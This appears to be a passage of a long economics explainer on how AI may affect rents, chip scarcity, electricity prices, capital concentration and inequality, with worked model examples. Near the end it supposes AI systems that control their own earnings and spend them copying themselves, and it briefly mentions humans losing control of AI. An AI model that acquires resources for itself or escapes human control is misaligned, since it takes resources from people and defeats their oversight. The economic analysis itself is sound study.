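These simulations use a stylised economy with perfect competition and a single fixed good, and do not forecast real rents. The most important simplification is that total resources are fixed. If AI also made people richer, rents could rise even while people spent more on automated goods. In the first example, if total resources doubled to 2,000 and spending on automated goods doubled to 1,200, the rent would double to 800.

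Higher rents do not necessarily leave tenants with less land. Once people have all the automated goods they want, the model gives each person's share of the land as

share of land used = (1 − d) × share of spending power + d × share of land owned

Spending power is the money a person has left after buying automated goods, excluding any land rent they receive. Once that rent is added, d is the fraction of the total that they spend on land, which is one half when k is 1. Suppose k is 1 and 100 people have equal spending power, but ten of them own all the land. Each tenant then uses 0.5% of the land. If everyone's spending power doubles, rents also double, and each tenant still uses 0.5%.

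If total spending power rises tenfold and the ten owners get the whole increase, rents rise tenfold, and a tenant whose income has not changed can afford only a tenth as much land as before. This is what happens to the workers in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. Whether tenants keep their homes therefore depends mainly on whether their incomes keep up with other people's, and less on how cheap machine-made goods become.

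Data centres could also compete directly with housing for land. Companies can build them in deserts, but so far have often built them near people. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) find that American counties with an existing or planned data centre have an average of about 509,000 residents, compared with 68,000 in other counties. Household incomes in the first group are also about a quarter higher. Developers look for fibre-optic cables, skilled workers and short distances to users. This puts data centres where land was already expensive, so high land prices nearby are poor evidence that the data centres caused them.

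### Do chips earn a lasting rent?

In the same model, a fixed stock of compute can lose nearly all its scarcity rent. In one simulation, people want a fixed quantity of automated goods, which producers make with a fixed stock of compute and some other resources. As productivity rises, producers can meet this demand with the same chips and fewer other resources. The total rent on the chips falls from 64 units to almost nothing, in an economy with 1,000 units of resources.

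A second simulation caps the quantity of automated goods that compute can deliver in a given period, and demand exceeds the cap. The goods become cheaper to produce, but buyers still have to outbid one another for them, and the total rent on compute rises from 446 to 607 units.

In practice, limits on computing are rarely that strict. Better software gets more work out of the same chips and electricity, so a shortage of either will last only if demand grows faster than efficiency and supply combined.

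Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips.

Rental prices for the H100 chip have both fallen and risen since 2023, while AI demand has grown. The International Energy Agency (IEA) lists memory and chip packaging among the shortages slowing data centre construction. Phones and laptops also need memory, so households may pay more for these devices until manufacturers build more factories.

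### Electricity bills

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (April 2026). The IEA projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Electricity use would then grow about 16% a year, far more slowly than compute, partly because newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity.

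A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a utility sells a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Its wires and other fixed costs come to $100 million a year, or 10 cents per kWh, and generation adds 5 cents, so customers pay 15 cents. A data centre then increases sales by 25%. The utility has to run more expensive power plants, which raises the cost of generation to 6 cents per kWh, but the fixed costs are spread over more sales and fall to 8 cents. Everyone's price falls to 14 cents. If the data centre also requires new power lines costing $50 million a year, fixed costs rise to 12 cents per kWh and the price rises to 18 cents.

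Data centres may have lowered electricity prices for American households until 2024. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4%. Companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres look better for bills than they are. To address this, the researchers use the length of each state's highways in the 1947 interstate plan to help predict where data centres are, since fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways. They argue that, after allowing for population and income, the planned highway length should affect today's electricity prices only through data centres.

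They calculate that data centres lowered the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, which is hard to believe. Data centres used 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, a little more than double their consumption five years earlier. Even if the extra power had cost nothing to supply, spreading the grid's costs over it would have cut the average price for all customers by only about 2.5%. Comparing changes within each state, without the highway plan, gives an effect about a tenth as large. The study is stronger evidence that data centres did not raise household rates nationally in those years than that they cut them substantially.

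Wholesale prices, which power plants receive for their electricity, did rise. Kay and colleagues simulate the American grid hour by hour with and without data centres, and find that data centres raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average. The increase was more than 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. Texas has the country's second-largest concentration, but prices there rose by less than a dollar per megawatt-hour (a thousand kWh), probably because the state built so many new power plants.

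When demand for electricity rises, grid operators turn to more expensive plants, and every plant running at the time receives the higher price. In one of the middle scenarios in Kay and colleagues, data centres added $34.4 billion to what buyers paid for power between 2021 and late 2025. Of this, $21.8 billion covered the cost of generating more electricity. The other $12.6 billion was extra income for generators above their running costs, which is a rough measure of scarcity rent. More than half of that rent arose in areas where regulators would normally return it to customers over time.

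The wholesale results are compatible with those of Watten and colleagues, because generation is only about half of a retail bill and the simulation leaves out the cost of wires. Kay and colleagues expect much larger effects by 2028. Data centres could by then raise wholesale prices by 20% if companies build a moderate share of what they have announced, and by 50% if they build all of it and run it constantly. A 20% rise would add roughly 10% to household rates. Goldman Sachs, cited by Fortune (2026), projects that AI construction will raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028.

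Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, estimate how much data centers would add to household electricity bills in Texas. If companies build all 371 projects announced for 2030, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts, household costs between May and October would rise by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Just over two thirds of the increase comes from wholesale prices and the rest from new power lines. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which recent year's weather they use.

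In these simulations, the amount of unmet demand depends heavily on location. If Texas built no new infrastructure, an extra 5 gigawatts of demand would leave about 0.03 terawatt-hours unmet in a season in Houston, but 18.7 terawatt-hours in Childress, in the rural north-west. If developers can build gas plants next to the data centres, household costs rise by 0.92 cents instead of 1.64. Building only a quarter of the announced projects would still cause 60% of the increase in wholesale costs, so cancelling some of them may help households less than one would expect.

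These increases have a limited effect on living standards today because electricity accounts for only about 1.3% of American consumer spending. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres would add roughly 0.12 percentage points to inflation in 2028 in their middle scenario. Housing takes up far more of most budgets, so a similar percentage rise in rents would hurt households much more.

### Other causes of higher bills

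Much of the recent rise in American electricity prices has little to do with AI. Average rates rose by 5.2% a year between 2021 and 2024, slightly less than other consumer prices. California added few data centres relative to its size, but its rates rose by almost 40% over that period, mostly because of wildfire costs. In Virginia, where data centres use more than a fifth of all electricity, rates rose at about the national average. The Center on Global Energy Policy finds that electricity prices outpaced inflation in 2025, but attributes this to several regional causes, not just growing demand.

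Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) names two other main causes. Fuel prices became volatile after 2021 because of extreme weather and rising exports of liquefied gas, and utilities spent much more on local distribution networks. Both pressures are likely to continue to 2030, though by then some of the network spending will be for data centres.

These causes also interact, so a bill cannot be split neatly into a fuel part and an AI part. Gas plants often set the wholesale price. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of gas in the summer of 2022, extra demand therefore became more expensive to supply. In simulations by Kay and colleagues, data centres raised wholesale prices by $1 to $5 per megawatt-hour that summer, but by only $0.50 to $2 in late 2025, when there were far more of them.

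Local effects can also disappear in national averages. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California examined electricity prices at individual points on the grid. They found that the part of the price that reflects crowded power lines rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after a location's first data centre opened. The National Center for Energy Analytics reproduces their results.

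### A shortage that higher prices have not fixed

The clearest sign of scarcity comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for an area stretching from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year, and some customers to promise to cut their use when power is short. The prices below, from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), are for one megawatt of capacity for one day.

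| Year of supply | Price | Estimated price without the cap | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $29 | no cap | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $270 | no cap | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329 | $389 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333 | $530 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325 | $555 | $16.4 billion |

PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's total to data centres, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total for the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive. Much of this is for data centres that do not exist yet, so customers can end up paying for forecast demand. In the previous auction, unbuilt data centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres, Utility Dive also reported.

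Part of the jump in 2025/26 came from a rule change that year rather than from demand. PJM counted many plants for less capacity than before, which reduced supply on paper. Many buyers have long-term contracts or their own power plants, so the totals overstate what customers pay.

High prices should attract new power plants, but so far they have brought very few. The latest auction ended 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's target, and new or expanded plants supplied only 525 megawatts, less than half a percent of the capacity sold. Nearly all the money will go to existing plants and to customers who agree to cut their use. Much of that money is therefore a scarcity rent, although the higher payments may also keep some old plants from closing.

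The response has been slow partly because PJM held the auction only 23 months before the power is due, instead of the usual three years or more. New power plants can also wait more than five years for a grid connection, and Watten and colleagues cite waits of up to seven years for gas turbines. PJM blamed the shortfall in the previous auction on a surge in demand from data centres combined with problems in global supply chains. PJM estimates that the price cap kept customers' bill $13.3 billion lower, but the cap also discourages some of the investment that would end the shortage.

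### Temporary and permanent scarcity

Even a long shortage of electricity differs from a shortage of land, because new power plants can eventually end it. Suppose scarcity lets a landowner charge an extra $1,000 a year forever. At an interest rate of 5%, the land becomes worth $20,000 more. If a power plant earns an extra $1,000 a year for five years, until competitors open, it becomes worth only about $4,300 more. Permanent scarcity creates larger fortunes, and tenants keep paying the higher rent. In the wage rule from the previous section, electricity counts as a fixed input only while new supply can't keep up with demand.

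An input that takes five years to expand can stay scarce for much longer than that. At the growth rate the IEA projects, data centres' electricity use doubles in five years, so power plants that would have ended today's shortage may open during a new one. Builders can plan for growth, but if they overestimate it, other customers may have to pay for plants and wires that nobody needs. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have therefore sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new users.

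PJM's forecasts suggest that supply might eventually catch up with demand. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that PJM expects peak summer demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, 222 in 2036 and 253 in 2046. Growth would slow from about 4% a year until 2030 to little more than 1% a year after 2036. An economy growing explosively would use far more power than this, but it could also have machines building the power plants.

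Local politics may limit supply even where building is technically easy. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters opposed the data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents cited air pollution and water use as well as electricity bills.

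Such votes may protect residents from higher bills and pollution, but they do little to reduce the world's demand for compute. Developers can build elsewhere, and owners of sites that already have permission and a grid connection can charge more. If enough places refused, the law would fix the supply of permitted sites, even if plenty of empty land remained.

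## Who owns the machines, and how income is divided among people

Higher rents and electricity prices raise the income of whoever owns the land and the power stations. If wages also shrink as a share of national income, what a family can buy will depend mostly on what it owns. Wealth has been more concentrated than income in every country and period with records. Returns on capital fell as it accumulated, which limited how much this concentration increased income inequality.

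### Why capital accumulation used to limit itself

A bus company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh bus. If it keeps buying buses, each one earns less, and the drivers can ask for higher pay because the company is now short of drivers. The two hypothetical economies from the section on growth show how much this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution. The table gives owners' income before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out capital.

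| Capital | Owners' income, elasticity ½ | Wages, elasticity ½ | Owners' income, elasticity 2 | Wages, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 900 | 18 | 162 | 396 | 88 |
| 10,000 | never gets there | – | 3,840 | 256 |
| 1,000,000 | never gets there | – | 362,400 | 2,416 |

In the first economy, capital grows ninefold and wages more than triple, but capital owners' combined income falls by almost two thirds. By then the owners earn less than the 45 units a year needed to replace worn-out capital, so in practice they would have stopped investing much earlier. In the second economy, owners' income keeps growing. Wages rise 60-fold, but labour's share of income drops from 40% to less than 1%.

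Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy* explains that when capital grows by 1% and nothing else changes, the return on a unit of capital falls relative to the wage. Capital's share of income grows if that fall is less than 1% and shrinks if it is more. In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the French economist Thomas Piketty assumed the fall would be less than 1%. The rich save more and earn better returns, so he expected the gap between their incomes and everyone else's to keep widening unless wars, taxes or wasteful heirs intervened.

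Most economists think Piketty was wrong about this. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, argues that the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, and that the usual estimates of the elasticity are well below Piketty's once they allow for depreciation. Depreciation matters because it doesn't shrink as capital becomes less useful. If a machine worth $100 brings in $15 a year and loses $10 to wear, its owner keeps $5. When the $15 falls by a fifth, to $12, the owner keeps only $2.

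### Trammell and Patel's argument

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agree with Piketty's critics about the past but think AI will make him right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Once robots and AI can easily replace labour, however, owners can keep adding machines without running short of workers. Nearly all income then goes to capital, so the distribution of capital determines the distribution of income.

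Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75, above the highest ever recorded for a country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

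But rich and poor Americans own different kinds of assets. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023, ownership of public companies was much more unequal than wealth as a whole.

| Americans ranked by wealth | Share of household stock holdings | Average holding, relative to the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
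| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel doubt that ordinary houses would gain much value from automation, since they do not help to make chips, robots or energy. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people. Their view is a guess about what people will want, and the housing models in the previous section suggest that city land could become more expensive if richer people kept competing for it. Even then, a family that has to go on living in its house gains little from a higher price.

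Pensions give many households an indirect stake in companies, but only some kinds, such as retirement accounts invested in shares, rise in value with profits. A pension that promises a fixed sum stays the same, and a state pension funded by taxes on wages would need another source of money if wages fell.

Two things could then widen the gap year after year. Some families save more of their income than others, and large fortunes tend to earn higher returns because their owners can afford better advice and have access to more investments. For example, most people cannot buy into private companies when those companies are growing fastest, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise partly to the growing importance of secret technology, which small investors cannot assess.

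Trammell sounded less worried about this in a 2026 interview with Patel. He pointed out that investors can still buy most of the market, and he expected the leading AI companies to go public. A public listing lets small savers buy shares, but they still need money to invest.

Inheritance would matter much more than it does now. Today young people save part of their wages and buy assets from older people, who sell them to fund their retirement. Without wages, children would own only what their parents gave them, and a family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the rich to use more trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could also grow quickly. American law requires them to spend 5% of their assets a year, but they could do that and still grow quickly if returns were several times higher.

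### Two families over fifty years

Suppose two families each own $250,000 of capital. One saves 20% of its income and the other 10%. In an economy that still needs workers, each family also earns $50,000 in wages, which grow by 2% a year, and capital returns 5% after depreciation. In an automated economy, wages are zero but capital returns 30%. In a third case, the thriftier family earns a 35% return because it has access to better investments.

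| | Income of family saving 20%, year 50 | Income of family saving 10%, year 50 | Ratio, year 50 | Ratio, year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and a 5% return | $207,000 | $174,000 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| No wages, both earn 30% | $1.38 million | $329,000 | 4.2 | 18 |
| No wages, returns of 35% and 30% | $2.58 million | $329,000 | 7.8 | 53 |

With wages, the ratio between the two families' incomes never rises above 1.5, because both earn the same pay and it grows faster than the capital income they reinvest. Without wages, the thriftier family's wealth grows by 6% a year and the other's by 3%, so the ratio between them doubles about every 24 years.

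Neither family is poor, however. In the automated economy, the family that saves less starts with an income of $75,000, which more than quadruples over 50 years. A third family that had lived on wages and owned no capital would have no income, and so nothing to save. For that family, starting without capital matters far more than any difference in saving rates.

It is also hard for a family to keep to a plan for a century. Patel suggested in the interview that the Rockefellers' heirs would be trillionaires by now if the family fortune had kept pace with the economy. Heirs spent money or gave it away, and before index funds it was hard to invest in the whole market. Trammell and Patel's prediction requires future fortunes to last longer than past ones did, so they rely heavily on trusts, longer lives and AI investment advisers.

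### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and know-how raise output quickly. If machines can run without workers, a factory owner has no reason to build where labour is cheap. To a first approximation, a country with a tenth as much capital per person as a rich country would then remain at a tenth of the rich country's income per person. Trammell and Patel credit this argument to Korinek and Stiglitz.

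Countries with energy or minerals may do better. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workforce. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, their gains would be limited for a long time. Foreigners also own much of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. If machines multiplied and could not easily do without land or energy, the share of income going to resource owners would rise, as an earlier section showed. Some poor countries could then gain a great deal, provided they still owned their resources.

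Trammell advises poor countries to buy shares in the world's companies now, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago who joined the interview, thought the result would depend on whether AI turned out more like electricity or like social media. Most of the gains from electricity went to the people and firms that used it, but much of the gain from social media went to the companies that ran it. A fund that owned a bit of every company would capture most of the benefit from AI if openly available models stayed only six to nine months behind the best, but it could miss most of it if a few private firms kept the lead.

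### Albrecht on capital's share and who pays a capital tax

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but argues that a rise to 70% or 80% is very different from a rise to 100%. He sees two ways for labour's share to reach zero. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people, or capital could grow forever while workers still earned something.

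Albrecht says perfect substitution would make labour worthless no matter how much capital there was. But in Restrepo's model, where people and compute are perfect substitutes, wages stay above zero and the labour share vanishes only because compute keeps growing. Both of Albrecht's routes therefore depend on whether capital can keep growing.

People keep investing only if a new machine earns enough to cover its loss in value plus the return savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5% a year. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year, so for investment to continue, a new machine would have to earn at least 33% of its cost each year, however many machines already existed. In the example with an elasticity of two, the return falls towards A as capital accumulates. If A is 0.36, the return stays above 33% and investment never stops. If A is 0.25, investment stops when capital's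 share of income reaches 0.25 ÷ 0.33, or 76%, leaving workers with 24%.

This is a fair warning against assuming that the labour share must reach zero, but depreciation is a weak reason for capital to stop growing. By Albrecht's figures, most of the 30% is obsolescence rather than wear. A $10,000 chip may lose $3,000 of value in a year because an equally good one then costs $7,000. The old chip still works, and the same savings now buy 43% more computing power. Obsolescence makes investors demand a higher return, but it also lets the stock of machines grow faster. A shortage of land or energy, which Albrecht mentions only briefly, is a better reason to expect capital to stop growing, but the income would then go largely to the owners of land and energy, not to workers.

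Albrecht also objects that the global, progressive tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend would reduce saving and lower wages. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax. If governments take half of all capital income, machines have to earn 10% before tax, so people build fewer of them until the return rises to that level. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. An agreement between all countries would stop capital from moving abroad, but it could not stop people from saving less. The easier it is for machines to replace workers, the more the capital stock shrinks.

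Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, but they think it is worthwhile if people want to limit inequality. In a note added in January 2026, they acknowledge that a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, would not discourage saving in a simple automated economy. They object that it would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, concentrated.

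Albrecht's argument is strongest while wages are still most people's main income. Later, how the government spends the tax revenue matters more. In the second economy in the table above, with 10,000 units of capital, a 10% tax on owners' income would at first raise 384 units, more than total wages of 256. If the government gave that revenue to workers, they would come out ahead even if the tax eventually halved their wages, as long as it still raised more than the 128 units they lost.

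### Would property law survive, and would new work appear?

Ben Thompson doubts both that this future would happen and that it would be bad. In his Stratechery article *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have every service they want, so it may not matter who owns the robots. That does not follow, because a robot that can cook for everybody will cook only for people who pay its owner or are given its services free. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi nevertheless expects that a very small tax could keep every living person in great comfort, provided people could still enforce it.

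Thompson also finds it odd to imagine that AI would have fantastic abilities but people would still control it under the property laws of 2025. He thinks losing control of AI is more realistic, and that if abundance did arrive, people's ideas about property would change. Zvi lists Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, that governments can still collect taxes, and that everybody respects property claims however large they become.

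Trammell and Patel's predictions hold only if human property rights survive, and their essay gives no strong reason to expect that they will. They partly address this by presenting the essay as an exploration of what follows from Piketty's model, not as a full forecast. They also think democracy could outlast the economic value of labour, because people who are not needed for production can still do enough damage to demand a say. In a comment under the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that this threat would weaken as states came to rely on machines, and might give rulers a reason to restrict people's freedom.

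Thompson also argues that new human work will appear. The share of working Americans in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later, yet people found better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects people to keep wanting other people as artists, entertainers and partners. An experiment that Imas described to Patel gives this some support. People offered much more for an art print made by a person than for one made by AI when only one copy existed. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print dropped sharply, while offers for the AI print stayed the same. The premium for human work may therefore be hard to preserve for anything sold in large numbers.

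Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, answers this argument, but first shows how it could be right. In his example, people initially value machine-made goods ten times as much as human services, but they tire of both. If the supply of human services is fixed at one unit per person, the labour share is 9% when each person has one unit of machine-made goods, 52% with five units, and 99% with ten. Workers can therefore receive nearly all income even if people have only a mild taste for human company, provided machines only make more of the same things.

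He thinks they will invent new things instead. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have wrongly predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost none of their money on singers, because they can buy cars and smartphones. Human services also take up time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector accounts for 1.1% of American output today, and its wages account for less than 0.6%.

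The Mongolian example is good evidence that new products can divert spending from human services. It is weaker evidence about the labour share, because people also made the new products, and Thompson's farmers found jobs making them. Trammell acknowledges that he may be wrong, and his forecast is about labour's share of income, not the level of wages.

### The American labour share in 2026

Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40%. Trammell and Patel note that it recently reached 44% in American businesses outside farming. Krugman (2026), in *The New Inequality*, cites reporting by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal that wages are a shrinking share of national income and corporate profits a growing one.

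One common measure of labour's share of income is employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in production. It leaves out self-employed people's earnings, so if an electrician quits a job to start a business, the measured share falls even if the electrician does the same work for the same money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' labour share includes an estimate of these earnings and still reached a record low in the third quarter of 2026, so self-employment cannot fully explain the decline. Neither measure includes what employees receive from shares they own, pensions already earned or government payments.

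Gross domestic income also includes the money needed to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose pay is 50 out of a total of 100. If firms switch to equipment that wears out faster, and output rises by 2 only to cover the extra replacement, pay falls to about 49% of the total even though nobody is richer or poorer. This can happen during an AI boom because chips and software have short lives. The total also includes sales taxes and tariffs, so raising them can reduce pay's share.

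Changes in accounting rules make it harder to compare the labour share over long periods. American statisticians now count spending on software and research as investment, which adds to measured capital income. Imas told Patel about research that found no fall in the labour share under constant accounting rules. Trammell cites a 2023 study by Joachim Hubmer that does find a fall over recent decades and attributes it to new uses for capital. Most of that period came before modern AI.

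AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. When chips are scarce, their makers earn high profits, which raise total income while pay stays the same. The low labour share is therefore consistent with either the start of the shift that Trammell and Patel predict or a profitable investment boom on top of older trends.

### Could lost wages shrink the economy?

Workers are also savers and customers, so lower wages might hold back output. In *Robots Are Us*, Seth Benzell and colleagues model the effect on saving. In their model, people work and save part of their wages when young, then spend everything when old, and some of them write software. When software starts to last longer, programmers are in great demand at first, but eventually the code they have already written reduces the need for their work, and wages fall. Young people then save less, which leaves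 the next generation with less capital to work with.

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* reports two simulations. When people save little, national income first rises by 7.8% and later falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. When people save much more, everyone is permanently better off.

These losses depend on old people spending all their capital and leaving none to their children. Trammell and Patel instead expect families that save most of their income to end up owning the capital. If they are right, capital will not run short, though most people may own little of it. Each period in the model also lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments time to start saving on people's behalf.

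Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, describes another way output can fall. In the model, a single firm employs everybody, sells everything and has a fixed amount of capital. Once automation is good enough, the firm replaces its workers because it saves more in wages than it loses in output. With the numbers Barkan uses, output drops from about 100 to about 60, and automation must become roughly two thirds more productive before output recovers. The model mainly illustrates a risk of monopoly, because under competition another firm could normally hire the idle workers and prevent the drop.

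A more common worry is that nobody will be able to buy what the machines make. Imas illustrates it with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over producing both, the workers have no income, and each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but total demand is only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

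Imas then works out the conditions for a real economy to shrink in this way. In his simplest model, which has no investment,

output = basic spending ÷ (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Basic spending is what people would spend regardless of their income. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. With a labour share of 60%, people on average spend 62% of extra income, and basic spending of 38 supports an output of 100. If the labour share falls to 5%, they spend only 23.5% on average. Lower prices raise basic spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output therefore falls to about 52.

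This happens only if the labour share falls, owners have nearly all they want, their savings don't flow into investment, and the government doesn't respond. The assumption about investment matters most. With basic spending at 40, output in the model would fall even if the labour share fell only from 60% to 56%. The American economy has grown through declines of about that size, because owners' savings paid for investment and other people's spending.

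Imas extends the model to include investment. To keep output at 100 after the collapse in wages, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half. He considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. In his example, output instead falls to about 37. Normally, interest rates would fall until firms wanted to invest all the extra savings, but there is a limit to how low rates can go.

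AGI, however, would create many profitable projects. If a robot can build more robots, or a data centre can do the work of thousands of people, owners have good reason to invest their savings in more of them. Patel called it crazy to imagine a world with AGI in which nobody wants to build more data centres. Imas largely agrees, and concludes that AI might slow growth by weakening demand but would probably not make the economy shrink for long. He also favours spreading ownership through a national fund that pays everyone a dividend, which would support spending and help people who had lost their wages.

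The owners may also find new things to want, as people once did with air conditioning and foreign travel. Even owners who had everything they wanted might keep investing for status. Trammell points out that two people competing to own the most capital could in principle be enough to drive capital's share of income to 100%.

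## An economy in which AI systems use resources for themselves

In the models so far, people have owned the machines and received whatever the machines earned. But machines also use resources such as electricity, repairs and space, and AI systems that controlled their own earnings could spend them on running and copying themselves. Two models, one from 2001 and one from 2018, describe economies in which machines multiply much as people did in Malthus's day. In both, human wages can fall below subsistence while output rises sharply, and how people fare then depends on how much of the capital and land they still own.

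### Machines that earn only what they cost

Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, imagines many jobs that each make the others more valuable. People's advantage over computers varies from job to job. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs, and wages first rise and later fall, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

The change could be quick. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the list of jobs as it is one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers' share of jobs rises from 25% to 75% in about four years.

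From then on, the price of machines sets the wage. Investors keep adding machines until a machine earns just enough to repay them, which happens when

yearly wage = price of a machine × (interest rate + rate at which machine prices fall)

The fall in a machine's price is part of the cost of owning it, as obsolescence was in Albrecht's argument. If the price halves every two years, it falls at a continuous rate of about 35% a year. With interest at 10%, a machine that costs $100,000 therefore has to earn about $45,000 a year to cover these costs, and a person who does the same work earns the same amount. Two years later, the machine costs $50,000 and the job pays about $22,500. At this rate, a wage that began at 20 times subsistence would fall to subsistence in less than nine years.

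In Hanson's main example, the economy grows 45% a year and the number of machines more than doubles every year. Income per machine falls, but average human income can rise as fast as output per person if people keep a constant share of the capital. If 5% of output went to work that only people can do, wages would also grow with the economy, but the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

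In *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) told a reader of an early draft that these results do not depend on whether machines are property or free agents. A free machine would have to repay whoever financed its construction, and competition would leave it nothing more. However, Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, as happens when land is fixed. The exponents on labour, computers and other capital add up to only 0.77, and he does not say who receives the rest of the income.

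### People and machines in one equation

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, names the missing input and asks who owns it. The source is a set of conference slides, which state the results without proofs, but the main example is simple enough to work through. People and machines appear in it on equal terms. Both supply work, and both absorb resources to maintain and multiply themselves. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, and to him the economic function is the same. Output is

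output = T^α × (A_h × people + A_m × machines)^(1−α)

T is a fixed input, such as land or energy, and its owners receive a share α of output as rent. A_h and A_m are the productivity of a person and of a machine. A person needs s_h units of output to live and reproduce, and a machine needs s_m units to keep running and replace itself. Both populations are stable when output exactly covers these needs:

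s_h × people + s_m × machines = output

Korinek calls the best combinations that satisfy this equation the Malthusian frontier. On the frontier, the number of people can rise only if the number of machines falls, and vice versa.

Whether people gain anything from machines depends on what the first one adds. In an economy without machines, people consume everything they produce, so output per unit of effective labour is s_h ÷ A_h. One more unit adds only a fraction 1 − α of that average, because it has to share the land. A machine supplies A_m units, so it adds more than it needs if

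(1 − α) × A_m ÷ s_m > A_h ÷ s_h

If α = 0.3 and T, A_h and both needs equal 1, a machine must be more than 1.43 times as productive as a person to raise the number of people the economy supports. A machine only 1.2 times as productive would lower wages and leave people with less overall.

Now suppose a machine is four times as productive as a person, so A_m is 4. Without machines, the equation becomes people = people^0.7, and the population is 1 (in millions, say). If people own everything and want the largest population possible, they add machines until another one produces only the 1 unit it needs. This happens when

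0.7 × 4 ÷ (effective labour)^0.3 = 1

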